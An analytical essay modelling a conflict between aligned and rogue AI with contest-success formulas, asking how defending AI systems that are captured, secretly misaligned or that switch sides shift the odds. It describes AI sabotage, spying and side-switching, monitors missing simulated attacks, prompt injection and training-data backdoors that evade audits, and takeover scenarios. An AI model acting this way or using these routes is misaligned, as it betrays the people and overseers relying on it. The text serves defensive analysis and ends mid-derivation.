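# Contest models of aligned and misaligned AI when defending systems can change sides

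## Contest models and the assumption that each side acts as one

A contest model is a mathematical description of a conflict in which each party commits resources to win a prize, and committing more improves its chances without guaranteeing victory. Economists developed these models to study rent-seeking, the effort that firms and interest groups put into winning favours from governments, and then applied them to wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reason in a similar way about a hypothetical conflict between AI systems that serve human interests and AI systems that work against them, where the resource is mostly computing power. They argue that if the systems on the human side hold nine-tenths of the computing power, the human side will very probably win.

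That conclusion depends on the nine-tenths staying on the side it was counted on. A hacker can take over an AI system that guards a power grid. The system may also have been hostile since its developer first switched it on, or it may decide during the conflict that it would do better on the other side. How far the odds then shift depends on how many defending systems leave, and on whether they only stop working or start working for the enemy.

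### Compute, weights and copies

Compute means the calculations that computer chips perform and, loosely, the stock of chips available to perform them. An AI developer first uses compute to train a model. Training sets the model's weights, the very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to an input. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Each running instance is called a copy. According to *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, a developer may train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processors, the usual AI chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Doubling the compute therefore roughly doubles the number of copies that can run.

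This is why people who write about AI conflict count compute much as older writers counted soldiers. Unlike soldiers, however, chips have no allegiance, so a data centre can run a defending system and, hours later, run that system's enemy.

The count is also crude. OpenAI has enough compute for about 10^25 operations a day. If a human brain needs 10^15 operations a second, the company could run around 100,000 digital workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses a different method and arrives at roughly 500 times as many. The value of a unit of compute in a contest is therefore not known to within a factor of a hundred.

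*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment in its glossary as making or changing an AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A misaligned system has aims that differ from those its developers intended. Such a system can behave well for a long time, so focusing on behaviour can leave its misaligned aims undetected.

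In a contest model, the aligned side consists of the humans and AI systems that the modeller counts as defending human interests when the conflict starts. A defender is an AI system that the aligned side runs and relies on in the conflict. The rogue side consists of the misaligned AI systems that fight the aligned side. Each side's compute share is the fraction of the conflict's total computing power that it controls.

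### How resources turn into a chance of winning

The heart of such a model is its contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. The older one, which Hirshleifer credits to the economist Gordon Tullock, depends on the ratio of resources:

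P = A^m / (A^m + R^m)

Here P is the aligned side's chance of winning, A is its resources and R is the rogue side's. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, which Hirshleifer calls the "mass effect parameter". The aligned side's odds of winning are (A/R)^m. With a 90:10 split of resources, A/R is 9, so the odds are 9 to 1 (a 90% chance) at m = 1 and 81 to 1 (98.8%) at m = 2.

| Split of resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
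|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 98.8% | 99.98% |
| 60:40 | 55.1% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| 50:50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A low m describes a conflict in which luck or surprise strongly affects the outcome. As m grows without limit, the formula becomes a step function, and the larger force always wins. Hirshleifer notes that this limit reproduces the combat equations Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. No AI war has occurred from which to estimate m, so a modeller has to choose it and should show results for several values.

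P can also be read as either a side's probability of winning everything or the fraction of a divisible prize that it ends up with. The arithmetic is the same, but a 10% chance of losing the whole future is very different from a certain loss of a tenth of it.

Hirshleifer's second family depends on the difference in resources and has the shape of a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(R − A)))

The constant k sets how much an advantage matters, as m does in the ratio formula. With 90 units against 10 and k = 0.04, P is 96.1%. Doubling both sides, to 180 against 20, raises P to 99.8%, whereas the ratio formula gives the same P in both cases. Anyone who uses the difference formula therefore has to define one unit, which is hard to do for compute. The ratio formula avoids this problem if a unit of compute is equally effective for both sides. If it isn't, one side's compute can be multiplied by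 a correction factor. For example, if safety restrictions made each unit of aligned compute half as effective, the 90:10 split at m = 1 would give 81.8% instead of 90%.

The two formulas differ most for weak opponents. Under the ratio formula, a side with no resources is certain to lose. Under the difference formula, a side with no resources facing one with 100 units has a 1.8% chance of winning at k = 0.04 and an 11.9% chance at k = 0.02. The formulas also differ on when an extra unit of resources most improves a side's chance of winning. In the difference formula, this happens when the sides are level. Hirshleifer thought this was truer to military experience, where moving from slightly smaller to slightly larger than the enemy gives an enormous advantage. In the ratio formula at m = 2, it happens when a side has about 58% of its opponent's resources.

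Hirshleifer advised using the ratio form when conditions are close to an ideal battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form when there are refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. A rogue AI that hides copies of itself on a few forgotten servers has a refuge, so the ratio form probably overstates how safe the aligned side is against it.

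The choice of formula also affects whether anybody fights. If neither side has committed anything, under the ratio formula the first to commit even a trivial amount goes from an even chance of winning to certain victory, so mutual restraint can never be stable. Under the difference formula, a small first move brings only a small gain, and peace can hold if the prize is not too valuable. Christian Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, fully analyzed the difference model and found that its one equilibrium (the pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its choice alone) is peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the circumstances.

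So far A and R have stood for what each side commits to the fight, which can be much less than what it owns. Poorer or smaller contestants have reason to commit a larger share of what they own, so they often improve their position relative to richer ones. This is called the paradox of power. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, add that the richer side does gain ground when decisiveness is high enough. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work out a case with m = 1 and equal fighting skill. If the prize is worth 100 and each nation owns at least 25, each spends exactly 25 and wins half the time, even if one of them owns 1,000. If one nation owns only 10 and the other owns 1,000, the poorer one spends all 10, the richer one does best by spending about 21.6, and the poorer one wins 31.6% of the time. The paradox disappears once the prize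 is so large that both sides commit everything they own. A war over the whole human future looks like that case, at least if both sides understand what is at stake, and each side's share of total resources would then matter again.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives the best-known argument that a side's share of resources determines how much influence it can expect to end up with. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, all hundred parties are in the same position, and each should expect 1% of the total influence. Together, humans then keep 99% in expectation.

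The strategy-stealing assumption holds that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much. Christiano applies it only to flexible influence, which people can decide how to use later, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Strategies for making money are the easiest to copy, since an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account.

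The example rests on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. The theorem covers games in which the players divide a fixed total and the rules treat every player alike. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players can guarantee itself (k−1)/k of the total in expectation. With k = 100, both fractions are 99%. In the proof, as in the example, the majority divides into k−1 teams of the opponent's size. Each team independently plays the opponent's strategy, so by symmetry the opponent can expect at most 1/k of the total.

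Two features of the theorem limit what it can support. First, the majority has to know the opponent's strategy in a form it can copy. Taylor concedes that this is a major problem, because the best way to gather resources depends on a player's position. Second, the share a coalition can guarantee itself changes in steps. A coalition with two-thirds of the players can secure two-thirds of the total, but a commenter pointed out games in which a coalition just short of two-thirds gets no more than half. Losing a few members near such a threshold can therefore reduce the coalition's take by far more than those members' own share.

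Christiano's argument depends on people being able to align the smart AIs they build. If they can't, "build a very smart AI" is a strategy open only to whoever shares that AI's aims, and humans cannot copy it. Christiano lists this first among eleven ways the assumption could fail and calls it the most important likely failure. On the evidence of late 2026, the condition does not hold. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on companies that pass their AI research to AI agents, describes alignment as unsolved and says it is increasingly hard to tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one with current tests.

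Several other items on the list would let a small rogue side do better than its share. It could threaten a plague that machines would survive, or threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. It could also commit more of its resources. If an AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything to influencing the future while humans devote a tenth of what they have, the AI contributes about 9% of the resources used for that purpose, which is another case of the paradox of power. In the comments, Wei Dai added that an AI that defers to its user's wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, which an unaligned competitor can exploit.

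Christiano judged that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from, with its failures treated as separate problems to solve. That seems a fair way to organise research. The assumption is a much weaker basis for forecasting who would win a conflict, because the first failure on the list already exists today.

In 2026, the machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger objected to the view that once alignment is solved, the outcome of the conflict depends on the numbers on each side. His example was an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. The AI in the exercise went conspicuously rogue, and the players unplugged servers internationally. They took a few months to lock things down. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers, and most of the players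 agreed at the end that it would regain power.

A role-playing exercise reflects its players' beliefs, so this is weak evidence about real conflicts, but it does expose a flaw in the count. The players had switched off every AI that might have fought for them, so A was close to zero, as was the rogue side's compute. A ratio of two tiny numbers can take any value, so the formula doesn't imply the near-certain human victory that the rogue side's low compute alone would suggest.

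Krueger identifies two more assumptions. The first is that people would let the defending AIs run the war effort. The defenders may have to be as capable and unrestrained as the attacker, and a public that trusts only simple, predictable machines might refuse to hand over that control. The argument from numbers also assumes that an aligned AI never has to worry about the systems it builds. Krueger has seen many people take comfort in AIs that go wrong only about 1% of the time, but has not seen a satisfactory argument that a few rogue AIs would do no great harm. Strategy-stealing would provide that argument if the other 99% stayed loyal.

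### The case for defence by AI, and the reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most detailed case for relying on AI-run defence. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings.

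Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of a disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined reduction of 10 to 20 times. That would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Even imperfect defences could deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position if they created a high chance that an attack would partly fail.

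The argument rests on three preconditions, which Buterin states openly:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the attacker.
- The attacker cannot hack every country's or city's defences and shut them down at once.
- The attacker does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage over hackers in the long run, because developers with capable bug-finding AI can remove flaws before they release their code. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. His remedy for AI persuasion is an AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person.

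Critics questioned whether the defenders' AIs would be loyal. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in the scenario's darker ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued more generally that all the defensive technology would come from AIs, and that the best AIs would be in the same coalition as the attacker. If a filter or vaccine stood in the way of a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it, or produce a poor version. Demski doubted that having more companies would help much, since they would all train their models by similar methods on similar data.

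Tom Davidson, who also took part, was more hopeful. He argued that sabotage of this kind leaves traces. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for the same, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that there would always be an innocent explanation for the gap, and that a few suspicious employees would not persuade the rest. He also thought aligned AIs that lag the leader by six months would probably lose. Davidson thought such a lag was tolerable, because building anything physical across the world takes years.

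Much of the disagreement concerns which side of the formula the defences belong on. Buterin's sensors and filters add to A only if the AI that designs and runs them is on the aligned side. If that AI is allied with the attacker, the same equipment adds nothing to A and may add to R, whatever the value of m. Buterin's case therefore requires at least one aligned defender that is independent of the leading AI and close to it in ability. Kokotajlo accepted that such a defender could prepare the countermeasures quickly enough, but thought it unlikely to exist, because the work needed to align an AI would put a company more than three months behind its competitors.

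### One actor on each side

All of these arguments assume that each side is what students of international relations call a unitary actor, meaning that it has a single will and what it owns stays with it. The assumption is hard to see in the contest formulas because a single letter, A, stands for the whole aligned side. In Taylor's theorem it is part of the definitions. Every player belongs to exactly one coalition throughout, and a coalition's policy assigns each member an action that the member cannot decline. The ninth item on Christiano's list, whether humans can coordinate as well as AIs with simpler aims, is close to this problem, but it concerns how efficiently the majority works together, not whether it stays a majority. In a comment, Christiano mentioned a further failure that probably belonged on the list, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed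 like a good idea at the time.

The aligned side of a real conflict would be a loose collection of actors. The leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the total that goes into A would include chips belonging to many owners, who run many different models. But the owners may not be the right units to count. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper on bargaining between humans and AIs, notes that copies of one model may bargain as a single party, in which case a model that runs in a thousand companies is closer to one actor than to a thousand.

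Some models already allow owners to lose control of part of their resources. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Gabor Pinter, 2026) describes an economy in which firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task the owners never authorised. Market prices limit diversion because the remaining useful compute earns more as agents divert more. The risk of a shared disaster weakens this effect, since a disaster would reduce the return to authorised work by more than it would reduce the agent's reward from diverting. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter's central estimates suggest the low level for now, but they rely on values obtained by asking AI models for plausible numbers. Unlike the contest formulas, this model allows an owner's control over compute to fail partially, although it does not include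 war.

In a war the failure costs more, because compute that goes over to the enemy leaves A and joins R. The theory of alliances has long dealt with partners who may turn on one another, but an AI defender can also leave in ways that an allied state cannot. Compute can leave the aligned side through three causes:

- **Capture:** an intruder takes over a defender, or disables it, whatever the defender's own aims may be.
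- **Latent misalignment:** the defender's aims already differed from its operators' before the conflict began, and nobody had noticed.
- **Deliberate switching:** a defender becomes a turncoat, choosing to change sides during the conflict because it expects to gain by it, a possibility that none of Buterin's three preconditions rules out.

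## Counting compute that is lost, idled or turned

Capture, latent misalignment and deliberate switching each remove compute from A. That compute then either joins R or works for neither side. A modeller can calculate how each outcome affects the odds before deciding which cause to worry about.

### Idling and switching

Let s be the aligned side's nominal compute share, meaning the share it appears to hold when the conflict starts. The rogue side then holds 1 − s. Suppose a fraction d of the aligned side's compute leaves. The aligned side keeps s(1 − d) wherever that compute goes. The rogue side stays at 1 − s if the compute idles, and grows to 1 − s + ds if it switches. In the ratio formula, the aligned side's odds of winning become:

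Idling: odds = [s(1 − d) / (1 − s)]^m

Switching: odds = [s(1 − d) / (1 − s + ds)]^m

With a 90:10 split and d at 20%, 18 of the aligned side's 90 units leave. The table gives its chance of winning.

| | Units | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 90:10 | 90.0% | 98.8% | 99.98% |
| 20% idles | 72:10 | 87.8% | 98.1% | 99.96% |
| 20% switches | 72:28 | 72.0% | 86.9% | 97.8% |

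Idling has little effect here, but switching sides matters a lot, even at high decisiveness, where the chance of winning still looks comfortable as a percentage. At m = 4, switching raises the chance of losing from about 1 in 6,600 to about 1 in 45.

A switched unit counts twice because the aligned side loses it and the rogue side gains it. The aligned side starts 80 units ahead. If 18 units idle, its lead falls to 62, and if they switch, it falls to 44. In Hirshleifer's difference formula, where only the lead matters, switching therefore lowers the logarithm of the odds exactly twice as much as idling does. With the constant at 0.04, P falls from 96.1% to 92.3% if the units idle and to 85.3% if they switch.

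In the ratio formula, switching sides does more than twice as much damage as idling when the aligned side is far ahead. With a 90:10 split, the first unit to switch takes away a ninetieth of the aligned side's strength and adds a tenth to the rogue side's. For small amounts, switching is then about ten times as damaging as idling. The general multiple is 1/(1 − s), where s is the aligned side's share of the total, which gives 2 for an even split and 100 for a 99:1 split. The larger the aligned side's nominal lead, the more it matters whether a lost defender idles or switches.

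### The break-even fraction

The rogue side may be able to use only part of what it gains. Let k be the share of turned compute that it can put to work, so that k = 0 is pure idling and k = 1 is full switching. (This k is unrelated to the constant in the difference formula.) The rogue side's total is then 1 − s + kds. The contest is even when the two totals are equal:

s(1 − d) = 1 − s + kds

Solving for d gives the break-even fraction, the loss that turns a nominal lead into an even fight:

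d* = (2s − 1) / (s(1 + k))

| Nominal share s | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 59.3% | 44.4% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 66.0% | 49.5% |

The break-even fraction does not depend on the decisiveness m, since equal forces have equal chances at any m, so it can be calculated even though nobody knows m. In the last column, where k = 1, the fraction stays below one half however large the nominal lead, so no amount of extra compute protects a side that loses half of its compute to the enemy.

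With stakes this high, the aligned side should aim for better than an even chance of winning. At m = 2, a 95% chance requires about 4.4 times the rogue side's compute. Starting from a 90:10 split, the aligned side can keep that chance if up to 51.6% of its compute goes idle, but only if no more than 9.6% switches to the rogue side.

k can also exceed 1. If safety restrictions make aligned compute half as effective, a 90:10 split is really 45:10. A defender that changes sides presumably drops the restrictions, so each effective unit the aligned side loses becomes two for the rogue side. A 20% loss then produces a contest of 36 against 28, or 56.3% at m = 1, and the break-even fraction falls to 25.9%.

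### What sets k

Turned compute is useful only while it has electricity, a network connection and valid credentials. If the aligned side still controls any of these, it can lower k.

The simplest case is a defender that runs only in known data centres. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting it down is then fairly straightforward, but becomes much harder once it has spread to personal computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes cutting the power either by disconnecting the whole site from its main and backup supplies or by unplugging only certain chips. Disconnecting the whole site also stops everything else there, so if loyal defenders share the site, it lowers k but raises d.

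Large AI systems can rarely be shut down with a single switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that companies were building layers of controls because powerful AI systems run across many machines. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs. At OpenAI, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

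Defenders can cut off turned compute only if they notice that it has turned. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the monitors never caught 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in ten trials, and caught only 8 every time. Undetected turned compute keeps its power and passwords, so its k is close to 1 whatever switches exist.

Control over compute also depends on who owns the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware controls for feasibility. Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's access, but they can't shut off machines on the customer's own premises. National shutdown powers have a similar limit. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the UK government rejected a legal kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little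 if the same system remained available elsewhere.

The United States has no AI kill-switch law, but a House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model from running and to cut off users' access to it. Its initial definitions cover only firms that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would not cover an army or a power company that ran a defender on its own machines for its own use, and k is likely to be high for those machines.

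A switch built into the chip would work no matter who owned the building. Ansari reviews one scheme that cuts a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, which would make k about 0.01. Ansari says such switches still need research, and that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years before enough chips carry them.

Whoever holds the licence keys would then control whether the chips run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a thief with the keys could issue unlimited valid licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips, including loyal ones. The paper suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop loyal chips. A turned chip would also keep running until its licence expired.

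Once a rogue system has copied itself around the world, local controls of this kind no longer reach all of it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three global options: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI that hunts the rogue system. None looked reliable. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations, and ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them. The first two options would also destroy or disconnect computing that the aligned side needs, so they reduce A as well as R.

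A single k for the whole aligned side hides these differences, so it is better to split the lost compute by where it runs. Suppose half of the 18 lost units are in a cloud whose provider is loyal and alert (k = 0.1) and half are on private premises with their own power (k = 1). The rogue side then gains 9.9 units, and the aligned side's chance at m = 1 is 78.3%. Nobody has measured k, so these values are illustrative, but k does seem to differ between the two kinds of site.

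### Defenders that stay and do harm

A defender can also stay in place but work badly, leak information or obstruct the other defenders. Economists study such behaviour as sabotage. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey, defines it as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning. The survey also quotes Thorstein Veblen's older definition, the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", which fits a defender that only slows down. Its examples include Microsoft employees who withheld information from colleagues to get ahead in a ranking, and the Watergate burglary, an attempt to steal a rival's information.

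These cases fit the formulas if each unit of compute is given two effects, one on A and one on R. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) models groups in which some members would be worse off if their own group won, such as a region competing to host an airport that some residents don't want. A group's effective effort is its members' constructive effort minus θ times their sabotage, where θ measures how effective sabotage is. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model by Baik in which unhappy members instead add their effort to the other group's, which is close to switching sides.

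The next table compares several things the same 18 units might do in the 90:10 case. The half-speed and leaking cases use made-up strengths.

| What the 18 units do | Units | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at half speed | 81:10 | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| Stand aside | 72:10 | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| Sabotage their own side, θ = 1 | 54:10 | 84.4% | 96.7% |
| Work normally but leak, each worth half a unit to the enemy | 90:19 | 82.6% | 95.7% |
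| Switch, k = 1 | 72:28 | 72.0% | 86.9% |

In this example, a spy that does its assigned work well does more harm than a saboteur, because a small rogue side gains more from a little help than from equal damage to its much larger opponent. The spy's good work also gives nobody a reason to suspect it. Sabotage would need a θ of about 2.6 to match the effect of switching here, meaning each hostile unit would cancel the work of 2.6 loyal ones.

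That isn't a high bar for an insider. A defender that filters sensor data for many others can spoil all their work by passing on false readings. If the compute that leaves both harms its old side and helps its new one, the break-even fraction becomes:

d* = (2s − 1) / (s(1 + k + θ))

With s = 0.9, k = 0 and θ = 3, the odds become even when the aligned side loses 22.2% of its compute to sabotage, half the loss needed under full switching.

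Research on sabotage also suggests which defenders an enemy would target. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in contests among individuals, the ablest rivals usually attract the most sabotage. In one model of a contest between two teams, however, a team can benefit from directing all its sabotage at the other team's weakest member, if the members depend on each other's work. Defences arranged in a chain look more like the team contest. Sabotage also tends to increase with the size of the prize, so we might expect a lot of it when humanity's whole future is at stake.

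Guarding against defenders changing sides also takes compute, and compute used to monitor other defenders isn't being used against the enemy. The survey cites a 2005 estimate that US firms spent 8% to 24% of their IT budgets on data security. If an aligned side used the same share of its compute to monitor itself, it would have between 68 and 83 of its 90 units left for the fight.

Most of the evidence for these patterns comes from laboratory games and sport, and mostly concerns rivals who sabotage each other. Chowdhury and Gürtler found few attempts to analyse sabotage in groups. Baik and Lee do analyse it, and in their model no member both helps and sabotages the same group. But they assume that everyone knows what everyone else wants. A defender that hides its aims would have to do some useful work as cover, so good performance doesn't prove loyalty.

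### Compute and access

Compute is a rough measure of strength even when no system changes sides. Ansari lists several ways to give a model abilities that its own training compute would not predict, including distillation, which transfers the abilities of a larger model to a smaller one.

Military historians have had the same trouble with numbers. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) recounts that Trevor Dupuy compared Allied and German forces in 81 engagements of 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently. The political scientist Stephen Biddle went further, arguing that superior numbers can be almost irrelevant, depending on how each army uses its forces.

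One of Lanchester's combat equations, which Hwang also sets out, shows how numbers and quality trade off. If every unit can attack any enemy unit, each side's losses are proportional to the other side's size, and a side's fighting strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. Ten units can match 90 only if each is 81 times as effective. After 18 of the 90 switch sides, 28 units face 72, and the rogue side needs to be only 6.6 times as effective per unit. A newer or less restricted model might have that much of an advantage, but few people would expect an 81-fold one.

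Turned defenders may improve the rogue side's quality. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short online essay that is by its own account not well argued, proposes that a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. For example, a system that finds security holes to close them can also exploit them. If that is right, a defender that changes sides brings attack skills and knowledge of its old side's weaknesses, and k understates the loss. The essay makes an exception for defence that rules out whole categories of attack, as mathematically verified software does, so a defender that can only verify software would be worth less to an enemy.

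The largest errors in the count come from ignoring what a defender can access. A defender might run on one of the aligned side's 90 units but hold administrator credentials for 45, including its own. If only its own unit is lost, the aligned side has 89 units against the rogue side's 10, and its chance of winning at m = 1 is still 89.9%. If the defender shuts down everything it can reach, the aligned side has 45 units against 10, and its chance falls to 81.8%. If the defender hands over all 45 units in working order, the aligned side has 45 against 55, and the rogue side is more likely to win.

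The remedy is to measure d by the compute a defender can stop or redirect, rather than the compute it runs on. If several defenders hold credentials for the same machines, those machines are lost when any one of the defenders changes sides, and they count only once if all of them do. Password stores, software-update servers and chip-licence keys need little compute themselves, but they should also be counted by the compute that a defender controlling them could stop or redirect.

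## Modelling the capture of defenders by intrusion

An intruder can make an AI defender change sides even if the defender's own aims are sound. The intruder can tamper with what the system reads, the machines it runs on, or the data it is trained on. The method of attack determines how much compute the aligned side loses, and whether that compute goes idle or switches sides.

### Ways in

Hostile text is the easiest way to capture a defender. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, browsers and code editors) read a lot of material written by outsiders. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that material and the agent follows it as if its user had asked. The agent then either uses its owner's permissions for the attacker's purposes (switching) or stops work (idling). Normally this captures one copy for one task, and restarting the copy clears it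 unless the text has reached the copy's stored memory. But reproducing the text takes no effort. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it.

Stolen credentials can cause a larger loss, because the loss then includes all the compute they can stop or redirect, whichever models run on it.

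Theft of the weights is different because the aligned side keeps both the weights and its running copies, so A does not fall. R rises only if the thief has idle chips to run the model on, or if the stolen model is better than the thief's own. The bigger danger is probably that a thief can rehearse thousands of attacks on a private copy unnoticed, then use the successful ones against the whole lineage, meaning all the running copies derived from one trained model.

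Whoever controls the machines can stop any model running on them or load a different one. The intruder can come from inside, as in 2026, when OpenAI's own agents took over one of its research clusters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A rogue side with a comparable model would therefore not need human hackers. OpenAI responded to GPT-6 Astra's abilities by encrypting the model's saved weights, restricting access to them and monitoring all of the model's tool use.

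The slowest way in is to poison the training data before the defender exists.

| Way in | What happens to the compute | What one success can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Switches for a task, or idles | One copy, or every copy that reads the text |
| Stolen credentials | Switches or idles, as the intruder prefers | Every copy and machine the credentials control |
| Stolen weights | Stays on the aligned side | No copy directly, but attacks on the lineage get easier |
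| Control of machines | Idles if the intruder stops the model, switches if the intruder replaces it | Every copy on those machines, of any lineage |
| Poisoned training data | Usually switches, once a trigger appears | The whole lineage |

### Loyalties planted in training

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The resulting models encouraged users to take extreme action that would benefit one politician, but only if the users already held extreme views favouring that politician.

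In new conversations that met this condition, models of all three sizes showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Otherwise they behaved almost exactly as they had before.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models in five ways. Auditors who did not know whom a model served found nothing, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in only 17% of tries. An automated auditing agent did no better without the name.

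Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100. Where one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. Where one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. These numbers are tiny, though finding a single poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data.

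They also planted a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the flexible loyalty needed the full 60,000. Making defenders stop work at a signal is therefore much easier than making them serve an attacker intelligently. Poisoning with few examples seems more likely to make a defender idle, or commit one scripted act of sabotage, than to turn it into a useful recruit.

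The experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones and tested only audits that question a model from outside. Methods that inspect a model's internal workings might do better. The models also gave bad advice in conversations, which is very different from changing sides in a war.

In a contest model, a secret loyalty falls between capture and latent misalignment, because an intruder caused it but it is already the defender's own aim when the conflict starts. The loss can also come all at once. Suppose a poisoned lineage runs on 18 of the aligned side's 90 units of compute, and 70% of that compute switches sides when the trigger appears. The split goes from 90:10 to 77.4:22.6, and at m = 2 the aligned side's chance of winning falls from 98.8% to 92.1%.

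### How capture spreads

Defenders that work together read each other's messages, so one captured defender may capture others. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that handles images and text. In each round, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair asked a question and passed on an image from its memory, and the other answered and kept the image. The researchers put a specially made image into one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents were behaving harmfully.

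Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. A pair can spread it only if the questioner carries it and the answerer does not, which has a probability of c(1 − c). In such a pair, the image takes hold with probability q. (Gu and colleagues call this β, a letter needed below for something slightly different.) There are half as many pairs as agents, and each carrier recovers with probability γ per round, for example because newer images push the harmful one out of its memory. In a large population this gives:

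c(t+1) = c(t) + (q/2) × c(t) × (1 − c(t)) − γ × c(t)

While carriers are rare, their number changes each round by a factor of about 1 + q/2 − γ. The image therefore spreads only if q is greater than 2γ. Above that threshold, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/q, however few there were at the start. At or below the threshold, the share falls to zero.

Starting from one carrier among N agents, the time needed to reach a target share c* is approximately:

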